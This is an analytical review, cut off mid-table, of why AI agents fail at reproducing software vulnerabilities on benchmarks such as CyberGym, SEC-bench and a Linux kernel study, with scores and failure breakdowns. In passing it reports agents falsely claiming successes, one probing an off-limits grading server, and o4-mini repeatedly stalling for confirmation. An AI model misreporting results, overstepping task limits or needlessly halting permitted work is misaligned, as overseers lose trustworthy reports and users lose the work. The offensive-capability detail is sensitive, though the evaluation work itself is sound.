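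In one failed run, the agent was working on Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. It had a crash trace, but it searched the source files for the word "atomic" ten times in a row without finding it. It eventually worked out that the target program takes its input in a binary encoding, then looked for sample files and found none. The agent lacked basic knowledge of how its input would reach the flaw, although the run looks like a resource failure because it ended at the step limit.

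In Wang and colleagues' example of an overlong PoC, the agent was writing a PDF file by hand and included a long string of zero bytes. The scaffold couldn't interpret the oversized command, which ended the run at step 95. This is a tool-use failure, but the agent's earlier PDFs hadn't worked either, because the program repairs damaged files and carries on.

Wang and colleagues compared seven models on the JPEG task that GPT-4.1 solved, and the other six failed. At least two failures involved basic tool use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a file with incorrect arguments, and SWE-Gym-32B tried to read a file from the wrong path. Three other models kept generating malformed images, which Wang and colleagues attributed to not understanding the conditions that trigger the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 tried many different PoCs without success. One task is far too small a sample to estimate how common each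 cause is, but it illustrates how much the cause can depend on the model.

o4-mini scored only 2.5%, largely because it kept asking the user for confirmation and then stopped. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues suspected that safety training caused this, but they didn't test it. This behavior doesn't fit well into any of the five groups of causes, and a scaffold could probably fix much of it by automatically telling the model to continue.

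Many of the remaining runs ran out of steps. Nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs ended without success after 80 to 100 steps, whereas most of its successes came between steps 20 and 80. Wang and colleagues conclude that 100 steps are enough for most of the tasks the agent can solve. That is plausible, but these results don't show how many of the runs stopped at the limit would have succeeded with more steps.

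Most failed runs in 2025 never caused a crash, and agents rarely failed because they had triggered the wrong flaw. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1 with OpenHands produced a PoC that crashed the fixed version in 1.3% of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 2.2%.

### Scores in 2026

Scores rose quickly after these experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Mythos Preview system card. Each model had one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Anthropic turned off the models' thinking mode but gave them a tool for writing down their reasoning between actions.

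OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports CyberGym success rates of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* also lists 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 79.0% for GPT-5.4.

Microsoft's MDASH scored 88.45% in May. *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) describes it as a system of more than 100 specialized agents that run on several models and check each other's findings. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, the competing entries from Anthropic and OpenAI each used a single model, so the ranking compares whole systems with models in simpler scaffolds.

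A month later, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported 96.5% for an improved version. This figure counts any crash, including those that CyberGym's before-and-after test would reject, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% or the scores in Wang and colleagues' paper.

| Reported | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | Wang and colleagues |
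| 2026, from 2025 experiments | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | MDASH | 88.45% | Microsoft |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | MDASH, improved | 96.5%, any crash | Microsoft |

The security company depthfirst writes in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that multiple companies now claim scores above 90%, but it doesn't name them or explain how they counted, so the scoring rule is worth checking for any such claim.

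Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by comparing each model's success rates on flaws published before and after its training data ended. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, a difference that could be chance, and the other three models they checked did about equally well on both. This test is hard to repeat on 2026 models because every CyberGym flaw was public by April 2025, so a model with training data from after that date has no newer flaws to compare.

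By late 2026, developers were giving more prominence to other tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results on CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery but not on CyberGym. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) leads with ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym. In ExploitGym, agents have to turn 898 fixed vulnerabilities into working attacks. CyberGym's makers have also moved on to CyberGym-E2E, which tests agents on finding and fixing flaws.

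### The last 52 tasks

The improved MDASH failed only 52 tasks, and Microsoft attributed each failure to a stage of its pipeline. In the scan stage, agents look for the flaw in the source code. In the validate stage, other agents argue about whether each finding is real, and in the prove stage an agent builds and runs a PoC.

| Stage | Failed tasks | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | 15.4% | The system didn't find the intended flaw |
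| Validate | 10 | 19.2% | The system found the flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm |
| Prove | 34 | 65.4% | The system didn't produce a working PoC |

Nearly two-thirds of MDASH's failures came at the last stage, proving, after it had found the flaw and accepted it as real. GPT-4.1 similarly failed most tasks even when given the fix, although the two systems are a year apart and differ greatly in overall success. Counting each failure by its earliest blocker biases the results toward early stages, which makes the large share for proving more convincing.

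The any-crash rule, by contrast, probably makes 18 an undercount of the failures to find or recognize the intended flaw. If MDASH overlooked that flaw but crashed the program in some other way, Microsoft counted the task as solved and left it off the list of 52.

Failures at the prove stage can have different causes. Some inputs, such as video files, fonts and PDFs, are hard to construct, according to Microsoft, because they have to pass the format checks and still reach the flaw. Of the five groups of causes, failures to construct them fall mostly under security reasoning. In other cases, the system resorted to fuzzing and ran out of time before it found a file the program would accept.

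Some of the prove failures came from the environment, even though CyberGym supplies the built program. In some cases, MDASH crashed its own copy of the software, but the same input didn't crash the benchmark's copy because the build settings or the chosen program differed. In several others, the build failed or took too long. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 34 failures had each cause, so the share due to errors in security reasoning is unknown.

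These failures are less surprising because an agent can't look inside the program running on the server. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* criticizes this setup because the agent can reason only from the source code and the program's final output. To follow its input through the program, an agent has to build its own copy, which brings back the build problems that CyberGym was supposed to remove.

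The failures at the validate stage are closer to pure reasoning errors. In one case, the scan correctly found a use-after-free but said only that some cleanup code might release the memory. The validating agents found no concrete path to the release and rejected the finding. When Microsoft reran the task with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the exact line and the function that releases the memory, which gave the next stage something to check.

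Microsoft reran all 52 tasks with newer models. The system solved 19 of them with newer OpenAI models in the earlier stages and Claude Opus 4.6 building the PoCs. With the same findings, it solved 21 when GPT-5.5 built the PoCs and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber did. Microsoft attributes most of the improvement to more precise findings from the scan stage. However, it doesn't report rerunning the original models on the same tasks, so they might also have solved some of the 23 on a second try.

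Only GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a working PoC for one of the newly solved tasks, which involved a flaw in an audio decoder. It modified the program to report an internal value related to the flaw, then searched for inputs that raised this value. The agent still had to know which value mattered, but it did not need to understand the whole audio format. Good tool use can evidently replace some reasoning about input constraints, so a failure on such a task could reasonably be classified as a failure of tool use or of reasoning.

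### Faults in the benchmark itself

As scores approach 100%, defective tasks make up a larger share of the failures. depthfirst reports that some of the failures it saw came from limits of the test setup, mismatched sanitizer reports or crash traces, and inconsistencies between the description, the fix and the reference PoC. It argues that the difference between scoring 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than security ability.

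The company gives no counts, and it has a commercial interest because it builds its own agent for CyberGym and has an internal benchmark that it plans to say more about. Its list also includes PoCs that triggered a different flaw. Those aren't benchmark faults, because the before-and-after test is meant to reject them.

Vague descriptions are the best-documented problem. Wang and colleagues had experts check 150 of the tasks that passed their filters, and six descriptions lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. At that rate, about 60 tasks across the whole benchmark would have this problem, though a sample of 150 leaves a wide margin of error. Microsoft found that, in the May version of MDASH, 82% of the findings aimed at the wrong part of the code came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file. Judging how much vagueness contributed would also require knowing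 how common such descriptions are among the tasks MDASH solved.

A vague description changes what the task measures, because an agent that has to search a large codebase for an unspecified buffer overflow is closer to discovering a flaw than to reproducing one. The task is still possible, since agents sometimes succeed with no description at all.

Microsoft also found PoCs that failed because of their input format. Fuzzing tools differ in how they pass data to a program, and MDASH had prepared some inputs for libFuzzer when the task required honggfuzz's format. Microsoft considers these reproductions otherwise sound. One could call this a fault in how the task is presented, but also an environment failure, because the agent misunderstood how the target runs.

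Unsolvable tasks should be rare. Wang and colleagues ran every reference PoC on both versions of the program before including a task, so at least one passing input exists for each task. Under the any-crash rule, GPT-5.5-Cyber left only 29 tasks unsolved in Microsoft's reruns, or 1.9% of the benchmark. Microsoft gives no matching figure for the stricter before-and-after test.

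## Failure lists drawn from reading transcripts

Shi and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 200 trajectories to learn why agents fail on CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark that requires them to find, trigger and fix a flaw. All the trajectories came from Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold.

The benchmark has grown to 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects, though most of the experiments used the first 615. A run succeeds if the agent's PoC crashes the original program, the agent's fix stops that crash, and the fixed program still passes its developers' tests. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of the tasks within the standard limits of 90 minutes and $10.

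Most failed runs ended before the agent had found and triggered the flaw, so they never reached the repair stage that the benchmark also tests. Opus 4.5 crashed the program in only 24.9% of tasks, so about 93% of its failures (75.1 of 80.8 percentage points) came before it had a working PoC. That share is at least 88% for every other system that ran under the same limits.

### Three groups of failures

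Shi and colleagues sort the failures into analysis failures, resource exhaustion and ineffective exploration.

In an analysis failure, the agent doesn't fully understand the flaw. It may find the right part of the code but fail to trace the path from the program's input to the faulty line. It may also lack specialist knowledge, such as cryptography or processor emulation. These are mostly security-reasoning failures in the sense used here, although someone could know a lot about security but little about processor emulation.

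The resource exhaustion group covers two different problems. In some runs, long outputs or large files fill the agent's context. In others, the agent gives up after a few failed hypotheses, often because the description of the flaw is vague. Those runs would fit better in another group, since the agent still has resources left.

In ineffective exploration, the agent ignores available feedback and tries arbitrary inputs. Ignoring feedback is a tool-use failure, but Shi and colleagues report that it often occurs with an analysis failure, because agents that can't understand the code resort to random attempts. Better tool use might not help much in those runs.

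The paper doesn't report the share of runs in each group or how many of the 200 runs failed. At the success rates Shi and colleagues report, one would expect about 162 failures if the sample came from runs with the $10 limit, and about 132 if it came from runs without it.

The list has no group for environment failures, although agents had to rebuild the software to test their PoCs. They were told that sanitizer settings may conflict and break the build, that working around this is part of the challenge, and that they should allow 20 minutes for a test because compiling takes time. On a slow project, a few tests could use up most of the 90 minutes, and a reader might record the result as a resource failure.

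The benchmark's makers had also removed many of the projects that are hardest to build. At one step of their selection, the number of candidates fell from about 1,200 to 800, mainly because an agent could not compile the project, could not find its tests, or changed the build scripts too much.

It is also unclear whether the agents in the sample were given a description of the flaw. The end-to-end instructions contain none, so the task tests discovery as well as reproduction. However, the paper's account of a typical successful run begins with the agent searching the description for function names and file paths, so the sample may include runs from a version of the task that supplied one. Without a description, an agent can fail because it never finds a flaw in several hundred thousand lines of code, which is a different problem from misunderstanding a described flaw.

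Agents given no description of the vulnerability often find a different flaw from the recorded one. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of tasks, but its fix also stopped the recorded PoC on only 7.6%. Shi and colleagues count a run as a success whether or not the fix stops the recorded PoC. A benchmark that required the recorded flaw would count many of these runs as failures.

### Failures due to limits on cost and time

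The trajectory analysis doesn't show how common resource failures were, but Shi and colleagues also report success rates with and without the $10 limit. These allow a rough estimate of the share of failures that more money would have prevented:

share recovered = (success without limit − success with limit) / (100% − success with limit)

| Model | Tasks | Success with limit | Success without limit | Gain | Failures with limit | Share recovered |
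|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 615 | 19.2% | 34.1% | 14.9 points | 80.8% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 920 | 37.9% | 62.6% | 24.7 points | 62.1% | 40% |

Removing the spending limit turned about 18% of Opus 4.5's failures and 40% of Opus 4.6's into successes. The two models were given different sets of tasks, so the gap isn't purely due to the models, though it would make sense for a stronger model to get more out of extra money.

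The estimate for Opus 4.5 probably understates resource failures as a whole, because the time limit seems to have stayed in place. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.5 solved 13.9% of tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within 60 and 34.1% within 90. The other models show the diminishing returns from more time that Shi and colleagues describe, but Opus 4.5 gained 9.3 percentage points in the second half hour and 10.9 in the third, so it would probably have solved more tasks in a fourth.

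Poor reasoning, as well as limited resources, may have contributed to the original failures in some of the recovered runs. An agent that reasons poorly about a flaw needs more attempts to trigger it, and a larger budget allows more attempts. If the figures with and without the limit come from separate runs, chance also affects the difference.

How a run ends can be very misleading about why it failed. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 limit. If all of these failed, the limit ended over 60% of its failed runs, yet removing it recovered only 18% of them. Most of the runs that hit the limit would evidently have failed anyway within 90 minutes.

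The limit also matters more for expensive models. Opus 4.5 costs much more per token than the other models, so $10 bought it less work. A price cut could have prevented some of its failures without any change to the model. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 10.4% to 10.6% when the limit rose from $5 to $10, and it did not improve between 60 and 90 minutes. Within these ranges, the budget explains almost none of its failures.

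*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, shows an even larger difference between models. It contains 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to search and what type of flaw to look for, and has 90 minutes to write a PoC. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 58.4% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 30.8%.

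The published figures imply that about 201 of Opus 4.6's 238 failures (84%) hit the time limit, compared with about 12 of GPT-5.5's 143 (8%). Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 73% of the runs it finished in time. The unfinished runs would probably have succeeded less often, since harder tasks take longer. Claude Code's successful runs took less than 40 minutes on average, and a typical run that reached the limit had already taken more than twice as long.

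Weaker models often failed before running out of time. The three open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested each solved fewer than 4% of tasks, but they used up their 90 minutes on only 4.6%.

### Scaffolds, feedback and a finished PoC

Shi and colleagues also compared two scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. They attribute the difference to OpenHands' tendency to load entire files, which uses many tokens and fills the context, while Claude Code searches for the relevant passages and keeps a to-do list.

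The explanation is plausible, but the scaffolds differ in other ways too, and no experiment changed only how they read files. The better scaffold nearly doubled Sonnet 4.5's success rate, but the gain was 5.2 percentage points, only about 5% of OpenHands' 94.6% failure rate. Most of the model's failures therefore had causes that changing the scaffold didn't remove.

In another experiment, agents retried the tasks they had failed. Each retry started with a fresh context that included a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed the checks. Opus 4.5 solved about 11% of the tasks it had failed, which raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of its failed tasks, which raised its rate from 10.6% to 15.4%.

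Shi and colleagues credit the feedback and say that a second attempt without it overwhelmingly fails again, but they give no figure. Luck mattered a good deal in the original CyberGym, where GPT-4.1 solved quite different tasks in different scaffolds. The second attempt also combined several kinds of help. An empty context could help an agent whose context was full or that kept repeating itself, while the explanation could correct a misunderstanding.

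The largest contrast comes from the patch-only task, where Opus 4.5 succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% end to end. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovering flaws is the main bottleneck. But the patch-only task supplies the PoC and crash log, so the agent no longer has to find the flaw or trigger it. The contrast shows that repair is relatively easy for these models, but it doesn't show whether finding or triggering the flaw is harder.

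### Lists without counts

Earlier benchmarks have similar lists. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, tested agents running GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications. At best, the agents exploited 13% of the flaws without a description and 25% with one. The researchers name five common ways of failing:

- **Insufficient exploration:** the agent doesn't try all the possible attacks.
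- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a tool incorrectly or inefficiently.
- **Limited task understanding:** for example, the agent scans every network port although its instructions name the right one.
- **Incorrect focus:** the agent studies the grading server, which is off limits, instead of the application.
- **Inadequate reasoning:** the agent can't fully understand a complex flaw, especially without a description.

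The list includes both tool misuse and poor reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues don't say how often either occurred. Their successful runs show that tools mattered. One scaffold had sqlmap, a program that automates SQL injection, and 68% of its successes when given no description involved reading a database. AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, had no successes of that kind. The agents with sqlmap still used it inconsistently. In one run, sqlmap confirmed a flaw, but the agents then made 12 failed attempts by hand before using sqlmap again.

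*SEC-bench* (2025), the predecessor of SEC-bench Pro, tests agents on 200 flaws in C and C++ programs. Agents either write a PoC or fix the flaw, and the paper counts failures for only one of these tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best success rates, 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for fixes.

For fixes, the paper reports whether the agent produced no patch, a patch in the wrong format, a patch that didn't compile or one that didn't work. With OpenHands, 62% of the failures were patches in the wrong format. For PoCs, the paper lists reasons for failure without counting them: the agent struggles to follow data through many files, long build logs hide important information, and the agent doesn't use a debugger. A script can detect a badly formatted patch, but someone has to interpret a trajectory to decide that a debugger would have helped, which is probably why some kinds of failure are counted more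 often than others.

*SEC-bench* reports how often the agents that built the benchmark succeeded at each stage. Starting from 898 reported flaws, they built the software for 81.7%, obtained a working PoC for 39.4% of those, and prepared a fix for 69.2% of the flaws with a working PoC. That works out to about 164 failures in building (24% of all failures), 445 in obtaining a PoC (64%) and 89 in preparing a fix (13%).

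Obtaining a PoC was therefore the main obstacle, even though counting each failure under its earliest blocker increases the number attributed to building. Some of the 445 failures don't reflect a lack of skill, because the bug reports contained no PoC or an outdated one. In a comparison on 50 tasks, dividing the work among specialized agents raised the success rate for building from 72% to 90%, but for PoCs only from 33.3% to 35.6%.

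A list of failures without counts is good evidence that each kind happens, since one clear case is enough. It can also suggest what to try next. Shi and colleagues propose specialized sub-agents for analysis failures and better context management for exhaustion. Either could be worth testing, but the list doesn't show which would help more, because that depends on how many runs each would rescue.

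A failure category's absence from such a list is weak evidence that it is rare. If readers had labeled all of the roughly 132 failed runs and found no environment failures, the true rate would probably be below about 2%. But when a paper only describes common patterns, a missing category may mean that nobody saw such a failure, that nobody thought it worth listing, or that the readers gave it another name.

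Failure lists are more directly useful to people who design graders. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes several ways in which a language model's PoC can be worthless even when the model has correct information about the flaw. The model may write the expected result into the PoC, trigger an imitation of the flaw that it wrote itself, or use the software in a legitimate way. A grader needs to catch these cases however often they occur.

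### Counting what the PoC did

Researchers can count what happened when an agent's PoC ran instead of judging why the agent failed. *Mastermind* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 in Codex eight attempts at each of 200 tasks. In 54 of the tasks, the agent's best result was a PoC that the server accepted but that didn't crash the vulnerable program. *Mastermind* calls these semantic failures, meaning that the agent missed the exact condition that triggers the flaw, and describes them as the most common kind of failure.

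The count of 54 is reliable, but the cause given for these failures is an interpretation. The examples, which include audio and archive formats, involve plausible malformed files that don't trigger the intended crash. But a PoC can also fail because of a simple coding mistake. Lee and colleagues found that only 132 of 3,486 rejected PoCs caused a genuine crash. Many of the others were PoCs for browser tasks that stopped with an ordinary JavaScript error. These were typically unfinished drafts that never reached the part of the program under test.

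Counting PoCs also gives more weight to agents that submit many of them. On the V8 tasks, Opus 4.6 submitted 927 PoCs and GPT-5.5 submitted 100. The two agents' failures also differed. On SpiderMonkey, 37.3% of GPT-5.5's rejected PoCs crashed the program in the wrong place or way, compared with 3.6% of Opus 4.6's.

The grading rule makes some successful PoCs look like failures. Lee and colleagues checked runs by hand and found 464 that had triggered the target flaw. A rule that requires a crash before the fix and a clean exit after it would have rejected 204 of them. In some of these runs, the fixed program still crashed on a closely related flaw, and in others it ended with a harmless error code. CyberGym's before-and-after test would accept the harmless error but not the related crash. Benchmark faults could therefore be much more common for browsers and kernels than the checks on CyberGym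 suggest.

Checking the submitted files can be more informative than the crash result. García-Carrasco and colleagues checked them for the image-format task on which one agent submitted 243 files with the wrong signature. In almost every run, the agent stated a hypothesis about the flaw within its first few messages, so the runs differed mainly in whether the agent built a correct file and examined it when it didn't work. The agent never submitted a file with the right signature in 13 of the 21 failed runs, but did in the other eight.

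The agents could mostly say what was wrong with the program, but many couldn't write a file that the program would accept. This finding comes from only one task and small models.

### Counting causes

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assigned a cause to all 1,353 failed runs in their main experiment. Their benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, in which an application breaks its own rules about who may do what. One log-management application, for example, let an ordinary user create an access token that belonged to an administrator. Nothing crashes in such a case, and the same request is legitimate when users make it for their own accounts.

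The agents had to find the flaws without a description. The researchers also renamed the applications and removed other clues to their identity, so that agents couldn't recall a published flaw. Six systems attempted each task twice, once with the source code and once without, and had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts.

| Class | What went wrong | Failed runs | Share |
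|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | The agent didn't work out who should be unable to do what | 468 | 34.6% |
| Process control | The agent repeated itself, or lacked the accounts or data its test needed | 328 | 24.2% |
| Wrong direction | The agent misunderstood the interface or pursued a different problem | 301 | 22.2% |
| Self-assessment | The agent misjudged a result, for example by reporting a success that hadn't happened | 195 | 14.4% |
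| Evidence handling | The agent saw the decisive evidence but didn't use it | 61 | 4.5% |

Of the failure types, policy inference is the closest to security reasoning. In one such failure, GPT-5.4 found four real defects in an application but missed that a certain user shouldn't have access to an unpublished release. In a process-control failure, GLM 5.2 found the relevant code for an online shop, then took 106 actions looking up made-up order numbers instead of creating an order to test.

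Security reasoning accounts for 35% of failures if only policy inference is counted, and 57% if the wrong-direction runs are included. Few failures come from the environment because the researchers supplied a working application for every task. These percentages don't apply to reproduction, where a description would often state the rule that the agent has to infer here.

The causes of failure also vary greatly between models. Policy inference accounts for 59.1% of Opus 4.8's failures but only 20.8% of GPT-5.4's. Going in the wrong direction accounts for 50.9% of GPT-5.4's failures, and process control for more than half of Kimi K2.6's. The overall figure of 34.6% is an average over these six systems, and a different selection could easily have put another class at the top.

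Opus 4.8 had about twice as many policy-inference failures as MiniMax M2.5, the weakest system (120 against 59, in 264 attempts each). Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be worse at inferring security rules, since it succeeded five times as often. Each run has only one label, so some MiniMax M2.5 runs with policy-inference problems were probably labeled with a different problem. The paper doesn't report who assigned the labels or how often different readers agreed.

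The spending limit mattered much less than in CyberGym-E2E. Only eight of the 1,353 failed runs stopped at the $5 limit, though others ran out of time. Yang and colleagues also retried ten tasks that none of the six systems had solved, adding two newer models and allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits, and the model providers' safety filters blocked 21. The extra time and money might have helped more on the rest of the benchmark, since every system had already failed these ten tasks.

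Restoring the applications' names helped far more. On 20 selected tasks, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8%, and policy inference made up only 4.9% of the remaining failures. Agents that recognize an application may remember its rules or past flaws and so have less to infer. Process control rose to 47.9% of the remaining failures, but some of that rise may come from the labeling. When a run left little evidence and no suitable PoC, Yang and colleagues labeled it a process-control failure by default and marked the label as low-confidence.

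*From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of penetration testing, allows several labels per run, so labeling one cause doesn't hide a second. Of its 291 failed runs, 80.8% involved a failure to turn knowledge of the flaw into a working procedure, 49.8% a failure to verify success, 42.6% a mistake about where or under what conditions the flaw applies, and 39.9% tool misuse.

These four labels alone add up to 213%, so the average failed run had more than two of them. At least a fifth of the runs must have had both tool misuse and a failure to build a working procedure. The 80.8% can't be compared directly with the 34.6% in AnonVul, because a problem that appears in four-fifths of failed runs may be the deciding one in far fewer.

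*AXE* (2026) comes closer to reproduction because its agents start from a report that locates the flaw. In 15 of 25 failed runs (60%), the main cause was that the agents misread what the flaw allows an attacker to do. Six of those 15 failures involved wrong assumptions about logins and permissions. Another four stemmed from a misleading description or category and could reasonably be blamed on the task information. With only 25 runs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 19 percentage points either way.

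## Removing tools and hints from an agent reproducing Linux kernel bugs

In their study of the Linux kernel, Pu and colleagues relied less on judging what went wrong in each failed run than researchers who label failures do. They ran one agent on the same 100 flaws several times, took away a different tool or piece of information each time, and compared the success rates. They also looked at which kinds of flaws the agent failed on, and examined 13 flaws it never reproduced.

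The flaws come from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers who demonstrate attacks on the kernel. Researchers had therefore exploited every flaw in the set before the agent tried it, so the agent's failure can't mean the flaw is harmless.

### How K-REPRO works

The agent, K-REPRO, receives only the commit that patched the flaw. A fixed script that uses no AI builds the vulnerable kernel with a sanitizer and starts it in a virtual machine.

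A language model then works on the PoC. It can search and read the kernel's source code, restart the virtual machine from a saved snapshot, and run commands inside it while reading the kernel's messages. It can also use the GDB debugger to set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line, and to inspect values in memory.

The model's instructions explain how to use these tools. They also give general advice: study the code before testing anything, form hypotheses, drop any that the evidence contradicts, and keep going.

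Pu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max with extra-high reasoning effort, which they call XHigh, and GPT-5.1 Codex with medium effort, which they call Medium. Because the settings differ in both model and effort, either or both could explain a gap in their results. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Success rates and repeated runs

XHigh reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws and Medium reproduced 47. The average run cost $4.02 with XHigh and $4.66 with Medium.

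Time and cost limits explain almost none of the failures. Each run had ten hours and no cap on cost, but the longest failed XHigh run ended after 71 minutes and the longest failed Medium run after about five hours, so the agent still had hours left when it stopped without a working PoC. Every successful XHigh run finished within 34 minutes. The agent may still have lost early findings from its context, since the average XHigh run included about 130 tool calls.

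Bad luck explains only a few failures. Pu and colleagues ran XHigh a second time with nothing changed, and it reproduced 52 flaws. It reproduced 45 flaws both times, 11 only the first time and 7 only the second. They then retried the 37 flaws it had failed to reproduce in either run. The third attempt reproduced one of them, and further attempts reproduced no more.

XHigh failed to reproduce 44 flaws in its first run and reproduced only 8 of them in any later run. It failed on the other 36 in every run, so the cause was probably something about the flaw, the kernel build or the model's abilities.

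Memory of published attacks doesn't seem to explain the successes either. XHigh reproduced 58.6% of the flaws fixed before the model's training cutoff and 52.4% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Taking tools away

The table shows the success rate in each ablation. All the other conditions stayed the same.

| Missing tool or information | XHigh | Medium |
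|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 56% | 47% |
| None, second run | 52% | Not run |
| Debugger | 55% | 47% |
| Command-line utilities for kernel subsystems | 46% | 50% |
| General advice in the instructions | 50% | 46% |
| Commit message | 39% | 36% |

The debugger made almost no difference, although the agent used it often. XHigh set breakpoints in 62 of its 100 runs. Pu and colleagues looked for other ways the agent might have inspected the kernel without the debugger, but found nothing comparable.

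They also read ten successful XHigh runs to see how the debugger had helped. The agent mostly used it to confirm that its PoC reached the right code or changed the right values. The results rarely led the agent to correct the PoC substantially or to fix a misunderstanding of the flaw.

The subsystem utilities are programs that administrators use to configure parts of the kernel, such as its network filter. When Pu and colleagues removed them, the way the agent worked changed more than how often it succeeded. Before the removal, 31 of the 56 successful PoCs from XHigh used command-line utilities. Afterward, 2 of 46 did. The agent made the same requests from C programs instead, and read more source code to work out how.

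In one case, the agent first wrote a C program whose request never reached the right part of the kernel. When it had the utilities, it switched to one of them and triggered the flaw without finding its mistake. Without them, it still triggered the flaw, but only after reading the kernel code that sorts incoming requests and correcting its program.

Without the utilities, XHigh's success rate fell by ten percentage points and Medium's rose by three. Pu and colleagues report that neither change is statistically significant.

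The simpler prompt kept the technical instructions but left out the general advice about hypotheses and evidence. XHigh lost six points and Medium lost one, though again neither change was significant. The number of XHigh runs with breakpoints fell from 62 to 21, and 16 of those 21 failed. Without the advice, the agent seems to have turned to the debugger mainly when it was already stuck.

### Taking the commit message away

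Removing the commit message, a developer's short explanation of a code change, caused the largest drop for both settings. XHigh fell from 56% to 39% and Medium from 47% to 36%, even though the agent could still see the code change.

Pu and colleagues sorted the messages by how much they reveal. The table shows how many flaws the agent reproduced in each group.

| Content of the message | Flaws | XHigh with message | XHigh without | Medium with message | Medium without |
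|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a triggerable problem | 13 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Mentions the problem but gives no steps | 79 | 44 | 29 | 38 | 28 |
| Gives concrete steps | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The uninformative messages made no real difference. Of the 17 successes that XHigh lost, 15 were in the middle group, where the message acknowledges the problem without giving steps to trigger it. The agent therefore needed help to work out what was wrong with the old code, and had not simply been following steps from the message.

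The agent could do without a debugger or specialized utilities, but removing a few sentences about the flaw reduced its successes by about 30%. This is the study's best evidence that not understanding the flaw limits the agent more than lacking tools does. CyberGym's results also support this, since GPT-4.1 did better with each additional hint.

The ablations never removed K-REPRO's most basic tools. In every one, it could still read the source code, compile and run a program, and see the sanitizer's report. Removing that report might have hurt performance a great deal. The drop from 56% to 39% also doesn't show why the other 44 runs failed when the agent had the message.

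### What 100 flaws can't rule out

Small differences between these success rates mean little, because XHigh's rate fell by four points between two identical runs. The six-point drop with the simpler prompt is barely larger than that.

The effect of the debugger is also uncertain. Between the two identical runs, 18 flaws changed from success to failure or the reverse. If removing the debugger changed about as many, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on XHigh would extend from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about seven. A debugger that helped with one flaw in 15 could easily have gone unnoticed.

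The effect of the commit message is much harder to attribute to chance. For XHigh, the agent reproduced 23 flaws only with the message and 6 only without it. If the message made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 0.2% of experiments. For Medium, the split was 18 to 7, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The 95% interval for XHigh's loss runs from about 7 to 27 points, so it overlaps slightly with the interval for the debugger. The two could matter equally, though this is unlikely.

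The evidence is least clear for the subsystem utilities. The published p-value for XHigh's ten-point drop without them is 0.20, which matches a test that treats the two conditions as separate samples. But the agent attempted the same 100 flaws both times, so a test that compares the two results for each flaw would be more sensitive. It would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the drop came from 14 losses and 4 gains, or about 0.10 if it came from 20 losses and 10 gains. Pu and colleagues report losses and gains only for the commit message. The utilities may therefore have helped XHigh, although Medium did slightly better without them.

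### Race conditions

A race condition is a flaw that appears only when two activities overlap in time in a particular way. For example, one part of the kernel may release an object just after another part checks that the object exists but before it uses the object. A PoC for such a flaw has to make the activities overlap at the right moment, so the same program may work on one run and fail on the next.

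Both settings did far worse on these flaws.

| Kind of flaw | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
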